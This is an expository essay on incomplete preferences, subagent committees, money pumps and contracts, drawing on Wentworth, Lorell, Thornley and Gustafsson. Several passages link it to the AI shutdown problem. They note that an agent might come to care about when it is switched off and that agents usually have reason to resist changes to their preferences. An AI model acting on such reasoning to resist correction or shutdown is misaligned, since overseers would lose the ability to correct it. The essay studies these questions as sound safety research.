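Another way to generate random preferences is to go through the pairs of options in a fixed order, flip a coin for each to decide whether to draw an arrow, and then add the arrows that transitivity requires. This gives a much smaller committee. *The dimension of sparse and co-sparse random graph orders* (Gao and Kumar, 2025) reports bounds by Bollobás and Brightwell which imply that, with a fair coin, the committee for 2^*N* options has between about √*N* and 1.15√*N* members. A system with 10²⁴ two-state parts would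 then need about a trillion subagents, which could physically exist but would be useless as a model of a mind. The estimates differ so much because the coin flips create long chains of arrows that rank almost every pair, whereas a typical partial order ranks only about three-eighths of them.

Neither kind of random order is a good model of a person. Someone who cares about saving lives and preserving beauty, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other, has preference gaps between countless pairs of options but needs only two subagents. Three subagents are always enough if the arrows from each option to its immediate improvements form a tree, with no loops even when their direction is ignored, according to a theorem of Trotter and Moore that Gao and Kumar cite. Human values probably follow a modest number of concepts, such as health or fairness, instead of varying arbitrarily between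 states of the world. This is a good answer to the objection that the model needs absurdly large committees, but it relies on the simplicity of a person's values, which the representation theorem does not guarantee.

### Description and mechanism

Wentworth noted that human behaviour looks highly path-dependent and hypothesized that, in most situations, it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers. He saw this as a theoretical basis for the popular idea that people have inner parts with competing wants. He gave no experimental evidence for the hypothesis, but he suggested that someone might someday test it by scanning a whole brain and calculating whether it contains one optimizer or several that negotiate, and said he would bet on several.

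One objection is that the unanimity rule does all the work in his argument and the subagents do almost none. Without the rule, subagents can produce the very cycles that Wentworth wanted to exclude. Suppose three diners rank the toppings as follows:

- pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy
- mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni
- anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom

Under majority voting, the group prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy, and anchovy to pepperoni. So the claim that a mind consists of subagents does not predict consistent choices unless it also specifies how the subagents decide. Wentworth agreed that the way subagents interact matters most, but noted that a system can behave like a unanimous committee without looking like one. Traders in a market, for example, in effect hold vetoes, though each cares only about their own goods. He suggested that parts of a person might likewise have vetoes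 over the things they care about, which would fit people's refusal to trade off sacred values such as loyalty or human life.

It is less clear that this model fits ordinary decisions, where a strong desire often overrides a weak one. A defender can say that the committee for a given decision includes only the parts of a person strong enough to block it. But if one identifies the members after seeing what the person chose, the hypothesis can fit almost any choice.

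The more basic objection is that the system may contain no subagents. It may have preferential gaps because it lacks the information or computing power to compare the options, yet the theorem still represents it as a committee. Wentworth accepted that a system can behave like a committee without being built as one, but conjectured that evolution would find efficient designs more easily among systems that really have subagents. Small changes to such a system would yield another committee that avoids cycles, while small changes to most other designs would produce a system that wastes resources.

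A system can behave consistently without containing real subagents. For example, it could have cyclic preferences and a memory that stops it from going round the cycle a second time. Wentworth observed that a committee can represent this system too if the memory counts as hidden state, but the system contains only a record of past choices and a rule for stopping. Whether evolved or trained systems tend to contain real subagents remains an empirical question, and Wentworth suggested looking at bacteria and trained neural networks.

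The distinction matters for any argument based on what subagents would do. Traders who each lose by the current arrangement have a reason to renegotiate it, because they are separate parties with their own interests. If an agent has preference gaps only because it cannot work out which option is better, a committee may still describe its choices, but the committee's members need not have a reason to bargain.

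## February 2023: where vetoes and maximal choice come apart

A committee with vetoes can't be led through a cycle of trades, but neither can an agent that refuses every offer. A more demanding test is whether the committee ends with a maximal option, meaning that it prefers nothing else it could have had. Whether it does depends on how the offers arrive. Thornley, posting as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), pointed out that two offers are enough to make a committee miss a better option.

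### When the veto rule reaches a maximal option

Suppose a waiter keeps offering every option on a finite menu of *n* options, whatever the committee holds. The committee never returns to an option it has left, so it can switch at most *n* − 1 times. Eventually it holds an option it will keep, and it refuses all the others. Under the veto rule, this means that it prefers none of them to the one it holds, so that option is maximal.

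The waiter needs to offer each option only once, in any order, for the committee to end with a maximal one. Suppose the committee ended with mushroom although it prefers pepperoni. If it had accepted pepperoni when offered, it would have traded only for something better afterward, so it could not have ended with mushroom. If it had refused pepperoni, it must have been holding mushroom or something worse, and then it would have preferred pepperoni and accepted it. The same argument shows that when the waiter offers only some of the options, as with the three random offers in *Why Not Subagents?*, the committee ends with something maximal among those options and its starting pizza.

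Which maximal option the committee reaches depends partly on where it starts. Pepperoni and anchovy are both maximal if the kitchen has no sausage. John and David can reach either from cheese, but from mushroom they can reach only pepperoni, because John vetoes anchovy. In general, the committee can end only with its starting option or something it prefers to that option. Someone choosing from the whole menu at once could take anchovy without going against any preference, so a default makes the veto rule stricter than maximal choice. The veto rule also ensures that neither man ends up with a pizza he likes less than the default.

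Starting from cheese, the pair end with anchovy if the waiter offers it first and with pepperoni otherwise. If each of the three toppings is equally likely to be offered first, they end with pepperoni two times in three. If the kitchen also ran out of mushrooms, that chance would fall to one half. So although the pair never end with mushroom, John has a reason to want it on the menu and David has a reason to want it off.

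Choosing a maximal option at each offer separately gives a much weaker guarantee. An agent with a gap between its current pizza and the one on offer may either keep or swap, since both are maximal. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide, and the waiter offers mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy at random with equal probability. The agent never settles on one pizza, and in the long run it holds pepperoni five-ninths of the time, anchovy a third of the time and mushroom a ninth of the time, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and could have kept the pepperoni.

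### Members who neither gain nor lose

Wentworth's veto rule changed slightly between 2019 and 2023. In the 2019 version, a subagent approves any change that does not lower its utility. In the 2023 pizza example from *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. A unanimous improvement requires that no subagent loses and at least one gains, so it is stricter than the 2019 rule and looser than the 2023 one. John and David are never indifferent between two different pizzas, so all three rules give the same result for them.

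The 2019 and 2023 rules give different results for the committee in Wentworth's 2019 example, where one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza and the waiter offers to swap it for one with both toppings. The pepperoni lover gains and the mushroom lover is unaffected. The committee accepts under the 2019 rule, but under the 2023 rule it refuses and so keeps an option that is not maximal. The 2019 rule has the milder fault of also allowing changes that make no difference to any member. The committee might swap two identical pizzas forever, though it would lose nothing by doing so.

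The fault in the 2023 rule disappears if no subagent's ranking has ties. Suppose one member ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and the other ranks them as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. This committee has the same preferences as the original one, but it accepts the pizza with both toppings under any version of the rule. So if every member has to gain, the committee's decisions depend on which subagents one uses to describe the agent, as well as on what the agent prefers. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this in their general claim that a system accepts a trade if and only if it prefers the new state.

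### Limited offers and missing defaults

So far, every offer has been open to the committee whatever it held. *Why Not Subagents?* also considers offers to swap one particular pizza for another, which only someone holding the right pizza can use. Suppose John and David have cheese, and people at other tables make three such offers, once each. The first gives pepperoni for mushroom, the second gives mushroom for cheese, and the third gives pepperoni for cheese. John and David cannot use the first offer. They accept the second, so they have no cheese left when the third comes. If they had turned down the second offer, they would have had pepperoni. If the offers came round again, they could still swap the mushroom for pepperoni.

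A single diner who took every improvement as it came would make this mistake too, so gaps in preferences don't cause it. Gaps create a further problem, which repeating the offers does not fix. Suppose the pair have mushroom and can only trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy every time, so they never get the pepperoni.

The veto rule also does not determine which of two pizzas the committee chooses when it holds neither. When a reader of *Why Subagents?* raised this case, Wentworth replied that the choice depends on the system's internal structure. For instance, if someone offers a market $5,000 for five shares, the traders could divide the sale and the money among themselves in many ways, and the market's preferences do not determine which.

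The lack of a default matters more when one choice follows another. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a puzzle that he credits to Hedden. One box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a diving holiday. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to keep. You cannot compare the two holidays, even when one comes with an extra $50. Putting the money in either box is therefore maximal on Monday, and keeping either box is maximal on Tuesday, wherever the money is. So an agent that applies maximality one day at a time may put the money with the safari tickets and then keep the diving tickets, when it could have had the diving holiday and the $50.

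A committee with vetoes keeps the box with the money if that box counts as its current option on Tuesday. If the other box counts as the current option, the committee keeps that one and loses the $50. The preferences do not determine which box is the default, so somebody has to decide. Bradley concludes that a maximal option is not always permissible. Hedden appears to accept instead that an agent may rationally leave the money behind. On either view, maximality applied to Tuesday's choice alone cannot prevent the loss.

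### The two money pumps

According to Thornley, no theorem shows that every agent must act like an expected utility maximizer or risk following a dominated strategy, which is why money pumps are important to the debate about coherence theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Under the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities, but this theorem also assumes complete preferences.

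Some readers thought this definition of "coherence theorem" was too narrow. One of them proved that if nobody can money-pump an agent, its preferences contain no cycles of a certain kind. But the proof assumes the agent puts a price on every possible swap, which an agent with gaps may be unable to do. Whatever the term covers, an argument against gaps still has to come from particular sequences of offers.

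Thornley discusses two money pumps in which the agent knows all the offers in advance. In the single-souring money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent starts with *A* and can trade it for *B*. If it does, it can then trade *B* for *A−*, a slightly worse version of *A*. In the single-sweetening pump, the last offer is instead *A+*, a slightly better version of *A*. In both pumps, the agent has a preferential gap between *B* and every version of *A*.

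Swapping pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom is an example of single souring. John's veto prevents the first swap. Without the veto, an agent that chooses a maximal option at each step may make both swaps. Its preferences never force it to, and if it tosses a coin at each preference gap, it makes both swaps a quarter of the time.

Going from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni is single sweetening. John again vetoes the anchovy, so the committee always keeps its mushroom, although two swaps would have got them pepperoni, which both men prefer. An agent that makes a maximal choice at each step can make the same mistake, but it can also swap. If it decides by coin toss, it keeps the mushroom half the time.

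Thornley discusses single sweetening only in a footnote, but it is the more serious difficulty for Wentworth's model. *Why Subagents?* set out to show that a system with preference gaps need not waste opportunities, and here the committee wastes one, although it never ends up with anything worse than it started with. If the committee does not know that the pepperoni will be offered later, Thornley would blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

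### Precaution

An agent that knows which trades are coming might try to avoid both pumps by being careful. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that the mistake in single souring is the first trade. By the second, the loss of the pepperoni is a sunk cost, and an agent that prefers neither mushroom nor anchovy to the other does nothing wrong by taking mushroom. But the agent could have foreseen that giving up the pepperoni might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. Under Gustafsson's precautionary rule, it would refuse such trades.

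The rule also works for single sweetening. The agent swaps the mushroom because swapping can lead only to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or anchovy, which is not worse.

Gustafsson then constructs a longer pump against the cautious agent. In pizza terms, it starts with pepperoni and receives four offers in turn. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and refusing them all leaves it with the pepperoni for free:

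1. Pay a penny and keep the pepperoni.
2. Pay two pence and keep the pepperoni.
3. Swap the pepperoni for anchovy.
4. Swap the pepperoni for anchovy and pay a penny.

The agent has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, and a difference of a penny or two doesn't give it one. If it is cautious, it reasons backwards from the last offer, where it might take the anchovy and pay a penny. It would be safer to take the free anchovy one step earlier. The two-pence offer therefore becomes a choice between pepperoni minus two pence and free anchovy. The agent has no preference between these either, so it might pay the two pence. To avoid that risk, it pays a penny at the start and gets nothing in return.

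The veto rule prevents this money pump. Neither man wants to pay for a pizza they already have, and John blocks both anchovy offers, so they keep the pepperoni and their money. The table shows the possible results of each rule, where *A* is the starting pizza and *B−* is *B* minus a penny.

| Rule | Single souring | Single sweetening | Four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | *A* | *A*, worse than *A+* | *A* |
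| Maximal choice at each step | *A*, *B*, or *A−*, which is worse than *A* | *B*, *A+*, or *A*, which is worse than *A+* | *A*, *B*, or *B−*, which is worse than *B* |
| Precaution | *A* | *B* or *A+* | *A−*, worse than *A* |

Gustafsson takes his money pump to show that rationality requires complete preferences. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options still ahead of it. The veto rule violates this principle, because a committee choosing between anchovy and mushroom keeps whichever it has. Thornley's proposal, a policy of never choosing something worse than an option one has turned down, also violates it.

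Separability has some appeal as a claim about rationality, since it is hard to say why an option that no longer exists should matter. But Thornley is asking whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and for that purpose separability would have to be a prediction about how they behave. That prediction is doubtful, because an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid losses without giving up anything it prefers, and training that penalizes waste might well produce such an agent. Thornley's policy depends only on past options, so it would not by itself stop an agent from keeping the mushroom in single sweetening. Rules that compare whole plans, which appeared that summer, cover that case too.

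### Foresight without promises

*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which the committee only needs to look ahead. John and David have pepperoni pizza, and many vegetarians nearby want to swap their sausage pizzas for mushroom. If somebody offers John and David mushroom for their pepperoni, they should accept, although both like mushroom less, because they can then trade it for sausage. If each man judges a pizza by what it will lead to, both accept both trades.

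Looking ahead does not help in single sweetening. John would give up the mushroom pizza for anchovy if he could count on getting pepperoni next. But anchovy is David's favourite of the three, so once they have it, he will veto the pepperoni. John foresees this and vetoes the anchovy, so they keep the mushroom pizza, which both of them like less than pepperoni. David would be better off if he could bind himself not to veto the pepperoni, which is the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell proposed four months later.

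## June 2023: subagents that sign contracts and complete their preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that a committee with the right kind of preferential gap can gain from contracts in which its members give up some of their vetoes, and that it has reason to keep making such contracts until it behaves like a utility maximizer. Wentworth's main claim in *Why Subagents?* had been that an agent with preferential gaps need not waste anything. He now thought that such an agent follows a dominated strategy, because it could commit itself to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones.

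### Soares's idea

Wentworth and Lorell credit the idea to Soares. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares accepts that a system can be impossible to exploit and still pass up certain gains, but he expects capable traders to take them. He says Alice and Bob would take both of the deals that Wentworth's market refuses, and Alice would then give Bob one of the two peppers she had gained.

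Soares thought Alice and Bob could manage even without trading between themselves. Suppose both know that the market is about to receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that costs them a dollar, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

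Wentworth objected that utilities have no common scale, so the traders can't simply do whatever raises the total. Soares agreed that the traders would need something besides their utility functions, such as each one's view of what is fair. The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* partly avoids this difficulty, because both parties gain from that kind of deal however their utilities are scaled.

Wentworth and Soares did not pursue the question for over a year. Wentworth returned to it when Thornley entered the AI Alignment Awards contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. If subagents could gain by closing the preference gaps that Thornley's proposal relies on, the agent might come to care about when it is switched off. Another group independently reached similar ideas in *Crystal Healing* (2023), which appeared later that month but was drafted before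 Wentworth's post came out.

### A contract for the pizza committee

The contract, signed before any offers arrive, covers the two pairs of toppings that the committee had left unranked. John agrees not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in exchange David agrees not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then ranks the toppings, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, sausage. Adding the two men's utilities gives the same order.

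Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate what the contract is worth, but we can do so for a small case. Suppose the pair start with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They always accept the first. Under the veto rule, they accept the second only if they have mushroom and are offered pepperoni. The table gives the chance of ending with each pizza and each man's expected utility.

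| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| Contract | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

The contract changes the result for only two of the nine possible pairs of offers. If mushroom comes first and then anchovy, John and David end with anchovy instead of mushroom, so David gains 2 and John loses 1. If anchovy comes first and then pepperoni, they end with pepperoni instead of anchovy, so John gains 2 and David loses 1. Before the offers arrive, each man expects to gain 1/9 from the contract. Soares's million-dollar offers have the same structure.

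The chance of anchovy stays the same because the two changes are equally likely. Suppose instead that each offer is mushroom with probability 1/4, pepperoni with probability 1/2 and anchovy with probability 1/4. David would then have to give up anchovy more often than John would have to accept it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the subagents draw lots when they sign the contract. John always waives his veto, and David waives his with the probability that keeps the chance of anchovy unchanged, in this case 1/2.

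| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 2/16 | 10/16 | 4/16 | 34/16 | 38/16 |
| Both always waive | 1/16 | 12/16 | 3/16 | 34/16 | 41/16 |
| David waives half the time | 1/16 | 11/16 | 4/16 | 35/16 | 39/16 |

If both always waive, John gets the whole gain, and David would even lose if he valued anchovy slightly more, say at 3.5 instead of 3. With the half waiver, David gains no matter how much he likes anchovy, because the chance of anchovy stays the same. The half waiver only replaces a chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni, which both men prefer, so nobody has to compare John's gain with David's.

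Other contracts also help both men. In the first example, given their utilities, both gain if one always waives his veto and the other waives his with any probability above one half. Each wants to be the one who waives less often, so they still have something to bargain over.

### The three steps of the argument

Wentworth and Lorell first generalize the contract to any strongly incomplete preferences, where *B* is preferred to *A* and *C* is unranked against both, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy on the pizza menu. The contract adds a preference for *C* over *A* with probability *p*, and a preference for *B* over *C* with probability *q*. The committee ends with *C* more often as *p* rises and less often as *q* rises.

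If the committee ends with *C* more often when both probabilities are 1 than it did without a contract, we can restore the original frequency by keeping *q* at 1 and lowering *p*. When *p* is 0, the committee ends with *C* less often than it originally did, because the only remaining change is that it sometimes leaves *C* for *B*. The frequency changes continuously, so some value of *p* between 0 and 1 restores it exactly. If the committee ends with *C* less often when both probabilities are 1, we can keep *p* at 1 and lower *q*, as David did. In both cases, the net effect is that the committee sometimes ends with *B* where it would have ended with *A*.

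One of the two probabilities is always 1, so the committee gains at least one new preference, and one is enough to remove the pattern. For example, if David keeps his veto after the lots are drawn, John's waiver still makes the committee prefer anchovy to mushroom. The committee then lacks a preference only between anchovy and pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell next show that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. They sort the options into groups within which the committee has no preferences. Suppose it has no preference between *X* and *Y*, and none between *Y* and *Z*. Then it can't have a preference between *X* and *Z*, because *Y* is unranked against both and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. So the groups never overlap.

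The groups can also be ranked. Suppose the committee prefers *X* to *Y*, and *X′* is in the same group as *X*. The committee must have a preference between *X′* and *Y*, since they are in different groups. If it preferred *Y* to *X′*, it would also prefer *X* to *X′*, but it has no preference between those two. So it prefers *X′* to *Y*. The same reasoning applies to the other members of *Y*'s group. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities. If John waives his veto and David doesn't, cheese gets 0, mushroom 1, pepperoni and anchovy 2, and sausage 3.

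Only a committee without strongly incomplete preferences is stable, because it already acts like a utility maximizer, while a committee with them has reason to sign a contract. When strong incompleteness occurs in many places at once, Wentworth and Lorell don't say which completion the committee will reach. They treat this as a bargaining problem and argue that, unless bargaining breaks down, the parties will keep bargaining until no strong incompleteness remains. They sum up the result as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

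They concluded that AI safety researchers either can't rely on incomplete preferences to make an agent safe or must find a way around the argument. They also challenged economists, arguing that if a market has no representative agent, its traders could all gain from a contract, and whoever arranges it could charge for the service. In a comment on Soares's dialogue, Wentworth guessed that such a contract would look like insurance.

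The utilities in the second step only rank the options, but expected utility theory requires more. Jesse Richardson, a reader, pointed out that an expected utility maximizer must also satisfy independence, and he suspected that contracts might make preferences complete but violate independence. Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into violations of independence. A violation could arise if John and David think it fair to toss a coin between pepperoni and anchovy, and so prefer the toss to getting either pizza outright. Independence rules this out for an agent with complete preferences, because it implies that a mixture of two options can't be better than both.

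### When no contract helps

The claim that strongly incomplete preferences always leave room for improvement is too strong. The proof assumes that the committee sometimes ends with *C* without a contract. John and David do sometimes end with anchovy if they start from cheese, but suppose they already have a mushroom pizza when they think of the contract. Under the veto rule, they will accept pepperoni if it is offered and will never accept anchovy. With the contract, they will still get pepperoni whenever it is offered, but they will get anchovy if only anchovy is offered. The contract's only effect is that they sometimes end with anchovy instead of mushroom, so John won't sign.

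If they already have anchovy, only John has something to gain, so waiving vetoes can't help both men, even though their preferences are the same in both cases and strongly incomplete. Starting from mushroom, the proof's method would require lowering *p* to 0 to keep anchovy as rare as before, which would cancel John's promise. Wentworth and Lorell had noticed a related problem, that the argument doesn't cover subagents who give one of the possible states a probability of zero.

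The contract is like insurance in that the subagents must sign it before they know whether they will need it. An agent facing a long and uncertain series of offers is in a good position to sign. An agent that already holds one of the unranked options may not be, and it can then keep the gaps in its preferences without wasting anything.

A randomized contract can also miss gains that a better contract would secure. Richardson considered a case where the only offers are to swap *A* for *C* and *C* for *B*. They arrive at random moments, the second kind three times as often as the first, and the committee must accept or refuse each one immediately. He took the argument to imply that the committee should always accept the first kind and accept the second with probability 1/3. If one offer of each kind arrives, in that order, the committee always takes *C* but goes on to *B* only a third of the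 time, so it misses a sure gain with probability 2/3. Richardson concluded that the contract doesn't turn the committee into an expected utility maximizer with certainty.

Wentworth replied that the contract in the proof only has to be an improvement to show that no undominated strategy is strongly incomplete, and that some other way of completing the preferences may do better.

This is a fair reply if a better contract exists, and in Richardson's example one often does. Suppose the pair start with mushroom and can trade for as long as they like. If both always waive their vetoes, they are certain to end with pepperoni. They never end with anchovy, with or without this contract, so this is the contract that the recipe should give. A probability of 1/3 balances the two streams of offers, but the contract has to preserve how often the committee ends with anchovy. If David draws lots once and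 waives with probability 1/3, John's expected utility is 5/3, which is less than the 2 he gets from keeping the mushroom.

Suppose trading has a time limit, with offers of anchovy for mushroom arriving once an hour on average and offers of pepperoni for anchovy three times an hour. If trading stops soon after the first swap, the pair will probably be left with anchovy. With the utilities in the table, John gains from mutual waivers only if trading lasts at least about 29 minutes. In a shorter session, no choice of probabilities makes both men better off, so the committee has no reason to change its strongly incomplete preferences.

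### Better odds without a better outcome

The contract can raise both men's expected utility without ever giving the committee a pizza it prefers to the one it would otherwise have had. In the example with nine pairs of offers, the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy in one case and anchovy with pepperoni in another, and the committee has a preferential gap between the two pizzas in both cases.

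Philosophers call this an opaque sweetening case, and they disagree about what an agent with preference gaps should do. Some hold that the agent needn't prefer one gamble to another if the second is guaranteed not to give a worse final outcome, so it could reasonably decline the contract. Others hold that only the chances of each outcome matter, so the agent must prefer the contract, because pepperoni or anchovy at equal odds is better than mushroom or anchovy at equal odds. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the second view in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

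John and David are two people who each expect to gain, so the question doesn't arise for them. But if an agent has gaps in its preferences and no real subagents, its preferences between pizzas don't settle whether it prefers better odds. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore needs something like Francis and Gustafsson's principle to apply to such an agent.

### Shortsighted trading and farsighted signing

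Wentworth and Lorell point out an oddity in their own set-up. When trading, the subagents accept a pizza only if they like it better than the one they have, ignoring what they could trade it for later. Yet they sign a contract purely for the sake of later trades.

One solution is to make the subagents farsighted throughout, so that each judges a pizza by what it is likely to lead to, as John and David did when they wanted mushroom in order to swap it for a vegetarian's sausage pizza. A mushroom pizza is worth less near the end of trading, when there is less time to find a vegetarian, or if vegetarians turn out to be rare. Because the value of a swap depends on when it happens and what the subagents have learned, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a contract should commit them to a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They think this would also deal with cases where moving from *A* to *B* closes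 off later options, such as a pizza that both men prefer to mushroom but only John prefers to pepperoni. If the subagents already count what each option leads to, the contract should still benefit them.

The other solution is for something else to do the planning. A designer might choose a shortsighted agent's preferences, or evolution or the training of a neural network might shape them. Thornley replied that coherence arguments are supposed to show that a capable agent will itself see the need to act like an expected utility maximizer, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's version shows only that a farsighted designer can sometimes do better by committing a shortsighted agent to certain trades. That would also be true of an agent with complete preferences, since a shortsighted diner would need a similar commitment to give up pepperoni for the mushroom pizza that vegetarians want. A designer who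 wants preference gaps for safety can also choose to leave them in.

Richardson defended the designer version. An agent with circular preferences that keeps paying to go around the cycle gets what it prefers at every step, so it isn't clear why it would want to change. In his view, people expect capable agents not to behave like this because some outside process has penalized the losses. If so, traditional coherence arguments also rely on a farsighted optimizer. This seems right as a prediction about trained systems, but it makes the argument's strength depend on what training penalizes. Thornley wasn't sure whether training would make gaps hard to preserve.

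Thornley also argued that a shortsighted committee has no motive to change. If it doesn't know that pepperoni will follow the anchovy, it won't regret refusing the anchovy, just as people don't usually think they made a mistake by not buying a lottery ticket that happened to win. If it does know, it can plan for the whole sequence of trades. Planning is enough for an agent whose preference gaps don't come from separate parties, but a committee whose members have opposed interests, like John and David, would still need a promise.

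The dispute is therefore partly about what kind of system has the incomplete preferences. In his comment on Soares's dialogue, Wentworth thought the argument was correct for markets of highly intelligent agents but was unsure about markets of weaker ones. An intelligence that begins as a market of weak subagents need not rewrite itself in this way as it becomes more capable, since the subagents may stay weak. He also wasn't convinced that making his own inner parts better negotiators would be the right way to extend his values.

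### Contracts over policies

Thornley had a further objection to the designer version, which applies even if the designer knows exactly which offers might arise. Suppose a shortsighted agent has to choose between *A* and *B* and faces one of two money pumps, each with probability one half. In the first, single sweetening, choosing *B* leads to an offer to swap it for *A+*. In the second, choosing *A* leads to an offer to swap it for *B+*. The agent has a gap between every version of *A* and every version of *B*.

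In pizza terms, *A* is pepperoni, *B* is anchovy, and the improvement is a free drink. If the agent chooses pepperoni with probability *p*, then with probability *p*/2 it gets plain pepperoni when it could have had pepperoni and a drink, and with probability (1 − *p*)/2 it gets plain anchovy when it could have had anchovy and a drink. The two probabilities add up to one half whatever *p* is, so giving the agent a fixed preference between the pizzas doesn't reduce its chance of following a dominated strategy.

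If the first pump has probability 0.6, an agent that always chooses anchovy reduces that chance to 0.4, compared with 0.5 for one that tosses a coin. No fixed preference does better. But always choosing anchovy also changes how often the agent gets each kind of pizza, so Thornley doubted that the new mix of results would always be better than the old one. He concluded that a designer gains from completing a shortsighted agent's preferences only if the designer expects some money pumps more than others.

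A contract over policies can avoid this problem if John and David know which pump they are in before their first choice. They can agree to take the anchovy when it leads to pepperoni with a drink, to take the pepperoni when it leads to anchovy with a drink, and to accept the swap either way. If they would otherwise have tossed a coin for the first pizza and vetoed every swap, each topping is as likely as before, but now it always comes with a drink. A shortsighted agent with a fixed ranking of the two plain pizzas can't behave this way, because the first choice has to depend on what comes next.

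If they don't know which pump they are in, no policy guarantees the drink, because whichever pizza they take first, there is an even chance that they would be offered the drink only if they had taken the other. But an agent with complete preferences would be in the same position, so incomplete preferences don't cause this loss.

With contracts over policies, a weaker version of Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion holds. Each policy is a point on a graph with David's expected utility on one axis and John's on the other. If the men can draw lots between policies, they can also reach any weighted average of these points, so the region they can reach is convex. A policy that can't be improved for one man without hurting the other lies on the upper right edge of the region. A straight line that touches the region there without crossing it corresponds to a pair of weights, and the policy maximizes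 the sum of the two men's expected utilities with those weights. With finitely many policies, both weights can be positive. So, for a given set of expected offers, an undominated committee acts as if it were maximizing a single utility function.

However, the weights can change with the pizza the men start with. When John and David hold mushroom, refusing anchovy maximizes a weighted sum only if John's utilities get at least twice the weight of David's. When they hold anchovy, refusing pepperoni maximizes a weighted sum only if David's utilities get at least twice the weight of John's. The veto rule is undominated from either starting point, but no single set of weights makes both refusals optimal. Wentworth and Lorell's argument would give a single set of weights if the men signed before knowing which pizza they would get first.

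An agent does not need a contract to follow an undominated policy. It can compare whole plans, rule out any that another plan beats, and choose freely among the rest. Thornley proposed this rule in his reply and called it Caprice. That August, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gave a formal argument that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow strictly dominated strategies.

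## Summer 2023: choosing among whole plans instead of single trades

### The Caprice rule

Under the Caprice rule, an agent with several utility functions avoids a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It can choose any remaining sequence, even at random. A committee following the rule rejects a plan if another available plan would be a unanimous improvement. Thornley named the rule after a similar one that Brian Weatherson had proposed for agents with several probability functions.

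In single souring, John and David have pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the rule excludes making both swaps, and they can end with pepperoni or anchovy. In single sweetening, they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom, so they end with anchovy or pepperoni.

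The rule also passes Gustafsson's four-offer test, because paying to keep the pepperoni is worse than keeping it for free, and paying for anchovy is worse than taking it for free one offer earlier. The veto rule, maximal choice at each step and precaution each fail at least one of these three tests.

In February, EJT had proposed that an agent never settle for something worse than an option it has turned down. The Caprice rule includes this policy and adds that an agent shouldn't settle for something worse than an option it can still reach, which is what single sweetening requires.

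Wentworth and Lorell's contract shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. If the agent knows which trades are coming, the Caprice rule has already reduced the probability of mushroom to zero in both pumps, so a contract has none left to shift.

This answer suits a single agent with gaps in its preferences better than it suits John and David. The rule gives the starting pizza no special status, so in single sweetening it lets the pair end with anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom they started with. John would also want the plan to leave neither man worse off than he was with the starting pizza. Only the plan that ends with pepperoni meets this condition, and it requires David to give up his veto over the second swap.

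Some critics asked how a policy of always refusing mushroom while holding anchovy differs from a new preference for anchovy over mushroom. Thornley answers that the plan only breaks ties. If the same agent later had a fresh choice between anchovy and mushroom, it could choose either. To escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, an agent with cyclic preferences must at some point choose an option it likes less than another available one, which an agent with incomplete preferences never has to do.

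Thornley conceded a different weakness, which he called a serious limitation. Agents usually have reason to resist changes to their preferences, because the changed agent would make choices that the present one dislikes. Filling a gap in an agent's preferences doesn't have this effect. If an agent that has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy comes to prefer pepperoni, it will choose something it was already willing to choose. The agent gains nothing by completing its preferences, but it may lose nothing either, so it has no evident reason to protect its gaps. Thornley hoped to find an argument that filling one gap leads to unwelcome choices elsewhere, or else to train agents to value keeping their preferences as they are.

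### Trades that may never come

Wentworth objected that the agent has to know in advance which trades will be available, which even an agent that thinks ahead may not know. When John and David are offered anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether they will be offered pepperoni later. Wentworth thought that small decision trees, which in effect give most trades a probability of zero, were a poor model of the world, and that the Caprice rule mostly exploited their shortcomings.

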